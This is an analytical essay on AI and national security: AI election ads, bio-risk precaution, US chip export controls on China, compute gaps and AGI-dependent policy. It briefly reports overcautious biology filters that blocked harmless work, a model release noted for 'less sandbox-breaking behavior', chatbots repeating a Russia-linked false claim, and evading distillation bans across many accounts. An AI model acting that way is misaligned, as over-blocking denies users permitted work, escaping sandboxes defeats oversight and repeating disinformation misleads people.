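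### The midterms of November 2026

American political groups spent more than $187 million promoting close to 300 AI-generated advertisements before the November midterms, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. AI may have made the videos cheap to produce, but groups still paid an average of over $600,000 to show each one to voters. Republicans sponsored most of the advertisements, but the Democrats won easily, including two Senate candidates whom the advertisements had attacked. The advertisements may still have helped the Republicans, because the Democrats might have won by more without them.

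Foreign operations also drew small audiences. The monitoring company Cyabra estimated that about one in nine posts on six races came from accounts that showed signs of being fake, but real users accounted for 99.8 percent of views on X, according to UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026). Cyabra found no evidence that the fake accounts changed any votes.

A few fakes spread widely. In October a Russian operation posted a video about a Democratic Senate candidate that researchers think was made with AI. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that the video drew about 857,000 views in a day after accounts with large followings shared it. Some of those views may have come from people in other states, or from voters who had already decided. Claims from fake videos can now also reach people through chatbots.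 Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who would ignore a stranger's post might believe the same claim from a chatbot.

Researchers can also take years to detect an effect. Hoodline's *Secret 2016 Web Ads May Have Tanked Wisconsin Turnout, Study Says* (2026) reports that a paper published in January 2026 linked targeted advertisements in the 2016 presidential election to lower turnout among nonwhite voters. The researchers thought the effect was large enough to matter in very close states. The advertisements didn't use AI, and people who saw them may have differed from other voters in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, this evidence took almost ten years to appear, so the absence of reported effects a few weeks after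 the 2026 midterms is weak evidence that nothing happened.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Waiting for better evidence is a poor plan if the first clear evidence would be an epidemic. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological-weapons project on its own, but argues that the inquiry should continue. Suppose that without AI, an attack that kills a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, for an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If AI made an attack 1.4 times as likely, the average would rise by 400 deaths a year. That would justify spending a good deal on prevention, even though almost every year would pass without an attack.

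Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such calculations applies here, because those figures are invented, and anyone can justify almost any policy by inventing larger ones. The same kind of calculation could support closing university biology courses or restricting the YouTube videos that beginners in the trial found so useful. Precaution can also lead to deaths if it delays a vaccine or treatment.

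Anthropic's filters blocked so much harmless work that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Biology blocks fell by about another 40 percent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic has also erred in the other direction, running its models without bioweapon filters for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

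The objection about invented numbers is strongest against expensive measures that would be useless if the danger turned out to be small. It is much weaker against checks on orders for synthetic DNA, on which the United States has just imposed new rules, according to a headline in Homeland Security News Wire. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the buyer whether the plan came from a model, a textbook or the buyer's own scientific training. Britain has committed £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab that will work on both medicines and safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports, and some of that work would be useful even if models never helped a terrorist. The evidence is strong enough to support measures like these now, but too weak to settle whether governments should keep capable models off the market. Governments could improve the evidence by funding a trial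 of about 500 people with current models, which would probably cost far less than the British lab.

Precaution is a weaker argument for emergency measures against AI persuasion. Elections happen often, and researchers can learn from each one without a catastrophe. The main obstacle is access to data, because social media companies decide what outsiders can see. Governments therefore have good reason to require those companies to share data on who sees political content, and much less reason to treat persuasive models as strategic weapons. A gradual loss of trust would be harder to detect by studying elections. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as made up, and that election results can't measure the resulting damage to institutions.

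## Whether access to chips decides who has these capabilities

A ban on chip sales can help only if a shortage of chips delays a rival's new AI capabilities or limits how much it can use them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says neither is true for China. He has an obvious interest in saying so because he sells the chips, but he also knows the supply better than almost anyone who disagrees with him.

### Huang's case for selling

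In his April 2026 interview with Patel, Huang said Anthropic had trained Mythos, the model that had started the argument, on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that China has plenty of such capacity. He said China makes at least 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips and has half of the world's AI researchers, cheap electricity, and empty data centres already connected to power.

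Huang accepts that Nvidia's chips are better than Chinese ones. China's factories are at the 7-nanometre stage of chipmaking, several stages behind the Taiwanese factories that supply Nvidia. But AI work divides easily among many processors, so a Chinese company can connect four or ten times as many chips. American data centres are short of power, so Nvidia has to get the most out of every watt, but a country with power to spare can use less efficient chips. Huang also said that 7-nanometre chips are roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which companies had trained most of the models then in use.

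He thinks algorithms matter more than hardware. He said transistors improve by about 25 percent a year, while a clever change in method can make a model ten times cheaper to run or train. On this view, China's greatest advantage is its many researchers, who have learned to be frugal because chips are scarce.

If China can build such models regardless, a ban mainly changes whose chips it builds them on. Chinese companies publish many of the world's leading open models, and in April most of these ran on Nvidia's chips and software. Huang fears that without Nvidia, Chinese developers will design their models for Huawei's chips, and that customers in India, Africa and the Middle East who download those models will want Huawei's chips too. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

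Huang also describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom and applications at the top. He says applications matter most, because the society that uses AI most will gain most from it. He asks why America should give up a huge market in the chip layer to protect companies in the model layer. He still wants some limits on sales. He told Patel that America should have the best chips first and the most of them, and in December he told members of Congress that there must be "boundaries", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (2026).

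### How much compute China has

Chinese companies don't seem to have enough advanced chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's Hopper-generation H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers with plenty of equivalent Chinese chips would have had little reason to pay that much.

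A leaked transcript suggests that those Chinese chips are scarce. In May DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that Huawei could make about 750,000 AI chips in 2026 for all of China's AI companies. According to the transcript, he had wanted 200,000 to train a leading model but received 16,000, and he expected the shortage to last about three years. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, but did not say over what period.

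Patel estimated that Huawei's 910C has between a third and a half of the performance of an H200. By that measure, 750,000 Huawei chips would match 250,000 to 375,000 H200s, and matching a million H200s would take about 2.7 to 4 years of Huawei's output. Newer Huawei chips would shorten that time. But the H200 is at least two generations behind Nvidia's best chip, according to Goel in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*.

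Memory is another weakness. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory repeatedly to generate text, so slow memory leaves the processor idle. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second. Huang said China has plenty of an older type of fast memory and can make up the difference by linking chips, each of which reads part of the model. This works, and Huawei is good at networking, but it uses more chips, and China is short of them.

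Extra electricity can't make up for missing chips either. Huang says that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, does 50 times as much work for the same energy. If Chinese chips match Hopper, a job that needs 100 megawatts on Blackwell would need 5,000 megawatts in China. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* reports that Malaysia's data-centre boom had added about 3,000 megawatts over a few years by January 2025. The figure of 50 is a seller's claim and probably describes a favourable case, but Huang can't easily promote Blackwell with it and also argue that Hopper-class chips are good enough.

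Estimates of America's overall lead over China in compute vary widely. Segal's figures for May 2025 gave America five times as much compute as China, Kahl's gave it seven times, and Patel's ten. Huang told Patel that America has 100 times more than anywhere else. He was arguing that America is safely ahead, but if he were right, China would be much further behind than even supporters of export controls believe.

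Huang is right that algorithms matter, but a laboratory with more chips gets more from the same algorithmic improvement and can test more ideas. Patel pointed out that leaders of Chinese AI companies have named compute as their main constraint. The claim about Mythos is harder to check because Anthropic has not said how much compute it used. Even if the final training run was modest, the experiments before it may have used much more.

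The argument about applications works against Huang as well as for him, because applications need chips too.

Huang's fear that the world will switch to Chinese hardware looks premature, because Huawei can't supply Africa and the Middle East on a large scale while DeepSeek gets 8 percent of the chips it wants. Patel replied to Huang that Anthropic already runs its models on three companies' chips, and that selling Teslas and iPhones to China did not stop Chinese rivals from overtaking them there. Huang answered, perhaps rightly, that customers change cars easily but rarely change computing platforms, as the long life of Intel's x86 design shows.

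### From the first controls to the H200

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The same rules covered supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China*. One test in the original rules was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, replaced this with a test of performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, so sellers could no longer comply by slowing down the connections. BIS also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop traders from sending chips on to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

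In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of the most advanced models. The government never enforced it.

President Trump changed direction on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to think that limited sales could slow China's drive to make its own chips while keeping Blackwell out of its reach. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but it would now judge each application separately.

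Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and they could not use up production capacity that Americans needed. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and they incurred a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the country. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) notes that sellers also had to certify that they had checked their customers and guarded against misuse through remote access.

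By May the Commerce Department had approved ten companies, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the buyers had held back because their government advised them to. The government was said to fear that someone might tamper with chips passing through America. In the summer Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent bring in about 10,000 H200s each. By November several large companies had received similar numbers, while about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. If Patel's comparison is right, that stockpile could provide more computing power than all the chips Huawei was expected to make in the year. Goel reports that Chinese companies are allowed to use H200s in Hong Kong, but the city has little spare power or data-centre space.

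Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and planned no more deliveries, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said China had already been refusing most deliveries. This makes 2026 a poor test of American controls on the H200, because Beijing was the main reason a Chinese company could not get one in November.

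### The rules in December 2026

Blackwell chips remain banned, and BIS has said since May that the ban also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Until November, though, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the chips stayed where they were. On that basis, Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere.

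A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H200s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips that a centre installed years ago if it later starts renting them to Chinese firms. Sellers must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. Operators that already serve such firms have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites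 and social media.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some American and pre-approved companies. It also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes bills before Congress that would go further by letting lawmakers review chip licences, having the Commerce Department track chips, and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. China has threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

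Weaker chips are still legal to sell. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of more than $35 billion.

### How long a delay to expect

A simple calculation shows how much time an advantage in compute might buy. Effective compute means the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Suppose a rival has one tenth of the leader's effective compute and both amounts grow g-fold a year. After t years the rival has grown by a factor of gᵗ, so it reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ = 10. The delay is therefore

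t = ln 10 / ln g years.

If the supply of computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithms don't improve, the delay is about 1.4 years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year and both sides use the improvements, g is 15 and the delay falls to about 0.85 years. The table shows the delay for different estimates of the gap.

| Leader's compute relative to the rival's | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 15 |
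|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Segal) | 12 months | 7 months |
| 7 times (Kahl) | 15 months | 9 months |
| 10 times (Patel) | 17 months | 10 months |
| 100 times (Huang) | 34 months | 20 months |

Even a large error in the estimated gap has a fairly small effect on the delay, since doubling America's advantage from five to ten adds only three to five months. For the same reason, a shipment that raised China's compute by a tenth would shorten the delay by about two weeks if g is 15. Patel is therefore right that every extra chip helps, but a single modest shipment helps very little with training.

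The delay is shortest when AI is improving fastest. If effective compute only doubled each year, a tenfold gap would last more than three years. If it stopped growing altogether, the formula would no longer apply, because the rival could catch up by running its chips for ten times as long. It would need 30 months to train a model equivalent to one the leader had trained in three. So if progress levelled off before AGI, chip controls could delay China's access to the last generation of models by perhaps two or three years, but could not prevent it permanently.

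### Why measured lags are shorter

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If g is 15, the formula gives a seven-month lag for a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute, so the compute gap Segal estimates would be enough to explain a lag that long. A four-month lag would imply that the followers had about two fifths of the leader's compute, which is far more than China has under any of these estimates.

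One likely reason is distillation, in which followers train their own models on a stronger model's answers. This saves much of the trial and error that went into building the stronger model, and it can be cheap. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $80,000 at OpenAI's price for GPT-6.2 Astra's output. AI companies forbid customers to do this and can close their accounts, but someone who spreads the questions over hundreds of accounts may look like hundreds of ordinary customers.

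Chip controls do little to stop a follower from copying a stronger model by training on its answers, though the follower still needs chips for that training. Copying can't put the follower ahead, because it can't start until the stronger model is available. Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos may therefore have delayed imitators in a way that a chip ban could not. The most capable models may have a longer lead over their followers than the general figure of four months.

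Chinese developers also use chips that estimates of China's compute can miss, including smuggled ones. Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, diverted such chips, and Huang briefly lost his job in November over his relationship with one of its former executives. He says that Nvidia obeyed the law and that, as far as he knows, Megaspeed diverted nothing. Nobody has published a reliable count of smuggled chips. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia plans to use software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diversion.

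Renting may have mattered more than smuggling. In January 2025 ChinaTalk's guests described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds, and said that it and other Chinese firms were behind much of the data-centre construction in Malaysia. Estimates that count chips by country leave this compute out of China's share. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Even the lower figure is more than four times what a year of licensed Hopper sales to China would bring Nvidia at the autumn's rate. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the chips. Within weeks of the rule, Gulf News wrote that the restrictions had reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. If confirmed, this would be some of the best evidence that access to chips matters.

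National totals also don't show how each country divides its chips. Suppose America has 100 units of compute, split equally among five companies that each use half of their share to serve customers. Each then has 10 units for building models. If China has 10 units, and one company gets four of them and uses three to build models, each American company has about three times as much compute for building models as that Chinese company. With g at 15, the delay is a little over five months. But according to the leaked account from DeepSeek, the company received about 2 percent of Huawei's expected output, which suggests that China was spreading its chips thinly.

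Finally, the measurements may make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and American companies often use a new model themselves for some time before releasing it.

None of these lags measures how much time the controls have gained, which is the difference between the actual lag and the lag China would have had without them. China might have been two months behind without controls, or not behind at all. The time gained is probably a matter of months, which helps only defenders who can finish their repairs that quickly.

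### How many copies a rival can run

Copying a better model doesn't provide more chips to run it on, so a shortage of compute can still limit the number of AI hackers, as Patel argued.

How much access to chips limits a government depends on how many hacking agents it wants to run. Suppose a server with eight H200s can run 50 agents at once. A thousand agents would then need 160 chips, which a state with first claim on the country's supply could find quickly. A Chinese company could rent enough chips for more than 4,000 agents from a single data centre abroad without reaching the new limit. A million agents would need 160,000 H200s, equivalent to about 40 to 65 percent of Huawei's expected production in 2026, by Patel's comparison. No export control is likely to prevent an operation with a thousand agents. A government could also run a million, but it would have to take chips from its own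 companies for as long as the operation lasted.

The shortage therefore falls mainly on ordinary users, because an intelligence service needs few chips and gets them first. Factories, schools and offices need many more and have to wait. Controls on inference are better suited to slowing China's AI Plus programme than to preventing espionage, and anyone who defends them on security grounds should say which of these goals they mean. Slowing AI Plus could matter a great deal over 20 years if the adoption view of national power is right.

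Even so, the controls restrict running models less than training them. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run models and keep their Nvidia chips for training, where the domestic ones have been less reliable. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia. Chinese companies have also legally ordered millions of graphics cards, which are less powerful than an H200 but could still run a lot of AI.

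### Whether controls build up China's chip industry

HotHardware's *From Ban To Fee* quotes an interview in which Huang said that "Export restrictions spurred China's innovation." He can point to Huawei's record year and to the Chinese chip companies that have gone public. He has also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to zero. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's chips for its next flagship model, despite its earlier trouble with them. Engineers who have no alternative to a difficult chip will find and fix its faults, which will make the chip easier for the next customer to use.

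Beijing has kept American chips out even when Washington was willing to sell them. In August 2025 it told data centres to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese makers. By November it was reportedly barring state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips, including Nvidia's H20, which America then allowed Nvidia to sell to China. It was also reportedly telling some centres to remove foreign chips they had already installed (PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*). A year later it was holding back the H200. This suggests that China would be trying to replace Nvidia with or without American controls. But all these decisions came after the controls began in 2022, so the controls may have helped convince Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers.

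Huang says that Nvidia would beat Huawei in an open market because its chips are better, but also that China loses little without them because Huawei can supply enough. When Patel pointed out the tension between these claims, Huang replied that people who can't get a better option take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese companies buy from Huawei, but Huang is also conceding that they would be better off with Nvidia's chips, which is why supporters of controls oppose selling those chips to China.

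For the next few years, the effect of selling H200s to China depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or production capacity. If Huawei has unsold chips, each H200 might replace one of them, which would weaken Huawei and add little to China's total. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, each H200 adds to the total without reducing Huawei's sales. DeepSeek got 16,000 of the 200,000 chips it wanted, and the price of H200 servers has tripled. Both facts suggest that production is the limit at present. If so, allowing in more H200s would give Chinese laboratories more compute without doing Huawei much immediate harm.

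Over ten years, Huang's argument is stronger, because Huawei can use the profits and experience from customers who have no alternative to build more factories and better software. The limits on chipmaking equipment then matter more than the ban on chips, since they cap how many chips Chinese factories can make, whatever the demand. A government could tighten those limits and still sell China some older chips. This was roughly the idea behind the H200 decision, but it could work only if Beijing let the chips in.

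## Which policies hold if AGI never comes

Even if AI helps hackers, speeds up targeting and may enrich the countries that use it best, a government could still be wrong to ban chip sales or fund a crash programme. The last step of the present-capabilities argument is to show that a policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and this has to be done separately for each policy. Today's models would be enough to justify some policies, while others make sense only because AGI might arrive. Supporters often defend both kinds with the same evidence.

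### Four worlds without superintelligence

In their Foreign Affairs article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) offer a way to tell the two apart. They ask whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the frontier or mostly adopting and imitating. Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight possible worlds.

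Worlds One to Four contain superintelligence, which won't arrive if AGI never does, so only Worlds Five to Eight matter here. In those four, AI is "bounded and jagged", meaning progress eventually reaches limits and systems may be superb at mathematics or coding but poor at judgement or physical work. The table gives the recommendations for the United States in each of these worlds.

| World | Chip controls | Research | Adoption at home | American AI abroad |
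|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five: hard to copy, China racing | Still valuable for slowing China | Well funded, but not at emergency levels | Push AI quickly into industry and the armed forces | Spread it early, before Chinese systems take hold |
| Six: hard to copy, China not racing | Not discussed, but critical technology stays at home | Time to concentrate on safety | Use AI for medicines, education and struggling industries | Share it with partners, putting safety ahead of speed |
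| Seven: easy to copy, China racing | Less benefit, and possibly harmful | At least as fast as China's | Bring products to market before rivals do | Make it a core aim of foreign policy, with public finance and open or widely licensed models |
| Eight: easy to copy, China not racing | Not discussed | Follows expected revenue, with a weaker case for public money | Led by the market, mostly with open models | Make American and allied systems the default |

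In all four worlds, the United States has reasons to use AI widely and to offer it to other countries. The advice on chip controls varies much more, depending on how easily China can copy a breakthrough. Controls slow China in World Five because it has no quick way around them, whereas in World Seven it can imitate what American companies have built.

If progress stopped now, the result would be a mixture of World Five and World Seven. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the leaders, which fits World Seven. But Chinese companies can't get enough chips to run their models as widely as they would like, which fits World Five. Sullivan and Feldman recognise that a model may be much easier to copy than the hardware behind it, but they still put both on one scale. Separate scales would be more useful for this decision, because chip controls do little to stop China from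 having a good model but do more to limit how many people can use it.

The framework is also circular, as the paper acknowledges. Export controls affect how hard it is to catch up, so a government can't first find out which world it is in and then decide on controls.

Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to test each policy against the world they consider most likely, then check how it would do in the most dangerous worlds and whether they could reverse it. Suppose a trade ministry thinks World Seven most likely. Chip controls look poor there, but dropping them could do great harm in World One, where superintelligence is possible, hard to copy and the object of an all-out Chinese effort. The ministry would then ask which mistake it could undo. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) points out that President Trump could remove the controls at any time without legislation.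 Nobody can recall chips that Nvidia has already sold. But customers who have moved to Huawei may never come back, so keeping the controls isn't fully reversible either.

The article gives no probabilities for the eight worlds, so two officials could both follow its method and recommend opposite policies. They would still know whether they disagreed about AI, copying or China.

### The case for looser chip controls

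Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a February commentary, uses Sullivan and Feldman's article to defend the decision to sell H200s to China. It grants that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been imminent and could be reached only with American chips, because a delay of a few years would then have given the United States a permanent advantage. But AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall", according to the commentary, so that reason no longer applies. Blocking sales shuts American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and helps Chinese suppliers take their place. It also hasn't stopped Chinese companies from building good models; Zhipu, for example, trained GLM-5 entirely on domestic chips.

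The claim about a wall proved a very poor guide to the next six months of AI progress. The commentary reported only modest improvements on some benchmarks and "no dramatic breakthroughs". Six weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos, which was far better than its predecessor at building exploits and, like GPT-5.5, beat the AI Security Institute's forecasts for cyber tasks. OpenAI's Astra followed in September. Adding data and chips alone may still improve models less than it used to, and the recent gains may have come from better training methods. Outsiders can't tell, because the companies don't publish enough about how they build their models.

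Brookings was on firmer ground in saying that Chinese companies would stay close behind despite the controls, as the measured lags confirm.

The commentary's main claim is conditional, however, so a mistake about scaling doesn't refute it. Without superintelligence, strict controls could lose their main justification even if ordinary progress were fast. The commentary's main weakness is that it uses only World One of Sullivan and Feldman's framework. They still consider export controls valuable in World Five, where nobody gets superintelligence. In World Three, where superintelligence is possible but easy to copy, they say chip controls would be essentially useless if China had developed its own alternative to American chips. Superintelligence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to justify strict controls in their framework.

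Jake Sullivan has since made the case for controls without relying on superintelligence. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) describes competition with China as a contest with "no end date", in which deploying a technology matters as much as inventing it. He wants a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies. These include advanced chips, because computing power speeds up work in almost every other field, including weapons. He answers the criticism that the controls drove China to build its own chips by saying that Chinese leaders had already made this a top priority. Sullivan helped create the controls as national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, so he is partly defending his own record.

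Asia Times gives a more direct military reason: modern weapons, from missiles and drones to satellites and fighter aircraft, depend on chips. This is a stronger argument for limiting chipmaking equipment than for banning sales of AI processors, because missiles don't use processors like the H200.

Some supporters of controls accept much of the Brookings claim. Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* says the economic case for the controls is weak and that they may not make much sense if transformative AI is far off. It supports them anyway, arguing that the harm could be catastrophic if China reached AGI first.

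### When a policy pays without AGI

A little algebra shows where these people disagree. Suppose a policy costs C. It brings a benefit of N if AGI never comes and a larger benefit, A, if it does. If p is the probability of AGI, the average benefit is pA + (1 − p)N. This exceeds the cost when

p > (C − N)/(A − N).

Suppose a policy costs 10 units and is worth 4 without AGI and 100 with it. The threshold probability of AGI is 6/96, or 6.25 percent, so anyone who thinks AGI is more likely than that should support the policy. If the policy were worth 12 without AGI, it would be worth more than it costs even if the probability of AGI were zero.

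Transformer seems to hold the first view of chip controls, with a low N and a very high A. Asia Times and Sullivan hold something like the second. Brookings puts N below C and thinks superintelligence is not close, so it favours looser rules. None of them gives numbers. Once a ministry has set AGI aside, p is zero and it only has to compare N with C. For that it needs evidence about the military and economic effects of the chips China doesn't get, rather than another argument about whether AGI is five or twenty years away.

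N matters much less to someone who takes the possibility of AGI seriously. In this example, the policy is worth adopting at any probability of AGI above 10 percent, even if it has no value without AGI. Two people who both put that probability at 30 percent could therefore disagree completely about N and still both support the policy.

They might disagree about A instead. A value of 100 assumes that the controls would gain enough time to matter, which people who expect AGI can't take for granted. If the controls gained only a few months and A fell to 20, the threshold with N at 4 would be 6/16, or 37.5 percent.

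The cost, C, can change as well. While other customers are waiting for every chip Nvidia makes, a ban on sales to China costs the company little immediate revenue. If that lowered C to 3, a policy worth 4 without AGI would be worth having. In a glut, the same ban would leave Nvidia with unsold chips, and C might return to 10. Part of the cost remains even during a shortage, because Huawei gains experience from every customer Nvidia turns away. Still, the case for controls that doesn't rely on AGI is strongest while chips are scarce.

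The threshold also rises if a policy would do harm if AGI never comes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If N were −20, with C at 10 and A at 100, the policy would need a 25 percent chance of AGI to be worthwhile. All these values are invented, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to guessed probabilities applies to them too. The calculation can't show who is right about chip controls, but it shows which guess each argument depends on.

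### How far each policy depends on AGI

The table sorts seven policies by how much of their value would remain without AGI. The rankings are judgements based on the evidence about cyber operations, war and the economy.

| Policy | Its value without AGI | Dependence on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and resilience | High, because models already find flaws faster than people repair them | Very low |
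| Testing military AI | High, because armed forces already use it to find targets | Very low |
| Wider adoption | Potentially large, but it builds up over decades | Low |
| Intelligence on rivals' AI | Prevents surprises and false alarms | Low |
| Chip controls | Uncertain, and greater while chips are scarce | Moderate to high |
| A state-led crash programme to reach AGI | Some useful research and power stations | Very high |
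| A treaty to prevent superintelligence | Little or none | Almost total |

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), argues that resilience, usually defended on safety grounds, can also be a competitive advantage. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. As companies connect AI agents to such systems, Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to offset part of what they earn from AI. In a survey he cites, only one in five companies had a mature way of governing their agents.

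Suppose one country gains 10 units a year from AI but loses 6 to accidents and misuse. A second country starts three years later and also gains 10 a year, but loses only 3. Seven years after the first country started, each has a net gain of 28, and from then on the second is ahead. Jackson is mainly concerned with more advanced AI, but the example works just as well with current models.

Frelinger and Mueller also make resilience central to their strategy for surviving the period before AGI. They would combine it with ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, and they explicitly do not aim to win the race or slow it down. CFG's *AI Preparedness* takes a similar approach for Europe, recommending twenty policies that each did well in five scenarios.

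Testing and training would in some ways be more useful if AI levelled off. When developers release a new model every few months, a unit that spends six months testing one may finish after its replacement is on sale. If the models of 2035 were only slightly better than today's, test results would stay valid for years, and officers who had learned when to distrust a system could keep using that skill. Adoption would benefit too, because an office that reorganised its work around a model wouldn't soon have to do it again.

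People who disagree about AGI can still agree on some policies. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon transforms the world. According to an abstract of the article, both sides want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, make developers more open about their work, have independent auditors check that work, improve governments' ability to track AI progress, and encourage useful adoption. The abstract's list does not include chip controls.

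Intelligence about rivals' AI is easy to undervalue if AGI seems unlikely. The policy in the earlier example costs 10 and is worth 4 without AGI and 100 with it. A government that puts the chance of AGI at 1 in 16 gains nothing on average by adopting it. If spies could tell the government in time, and with certainty, whether AGI was coming, it would adopt the policy only when needed and gain 90 units one time in 16. That averages about 5.6 units, more than half the policy's cost. Compared with adopting the policy blindly, the entire gain comes from avoiding a loss of 6 units in the 15 cases in 16 in which AGI doesn't arrive. Real intelligence is never so reliable, but part of its value is that it can help a government avoid unnecessary spending.

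In a RAND exercise described by Girven, China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. Even experienced policymakers struggled with this scenario over six runs. Officials who can't check either claim could easily ignore a real breakthrough or spend a fortune on a false one. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress, how quickly others reproduce it and where China invests, and to revise the odds of each world accordingly.

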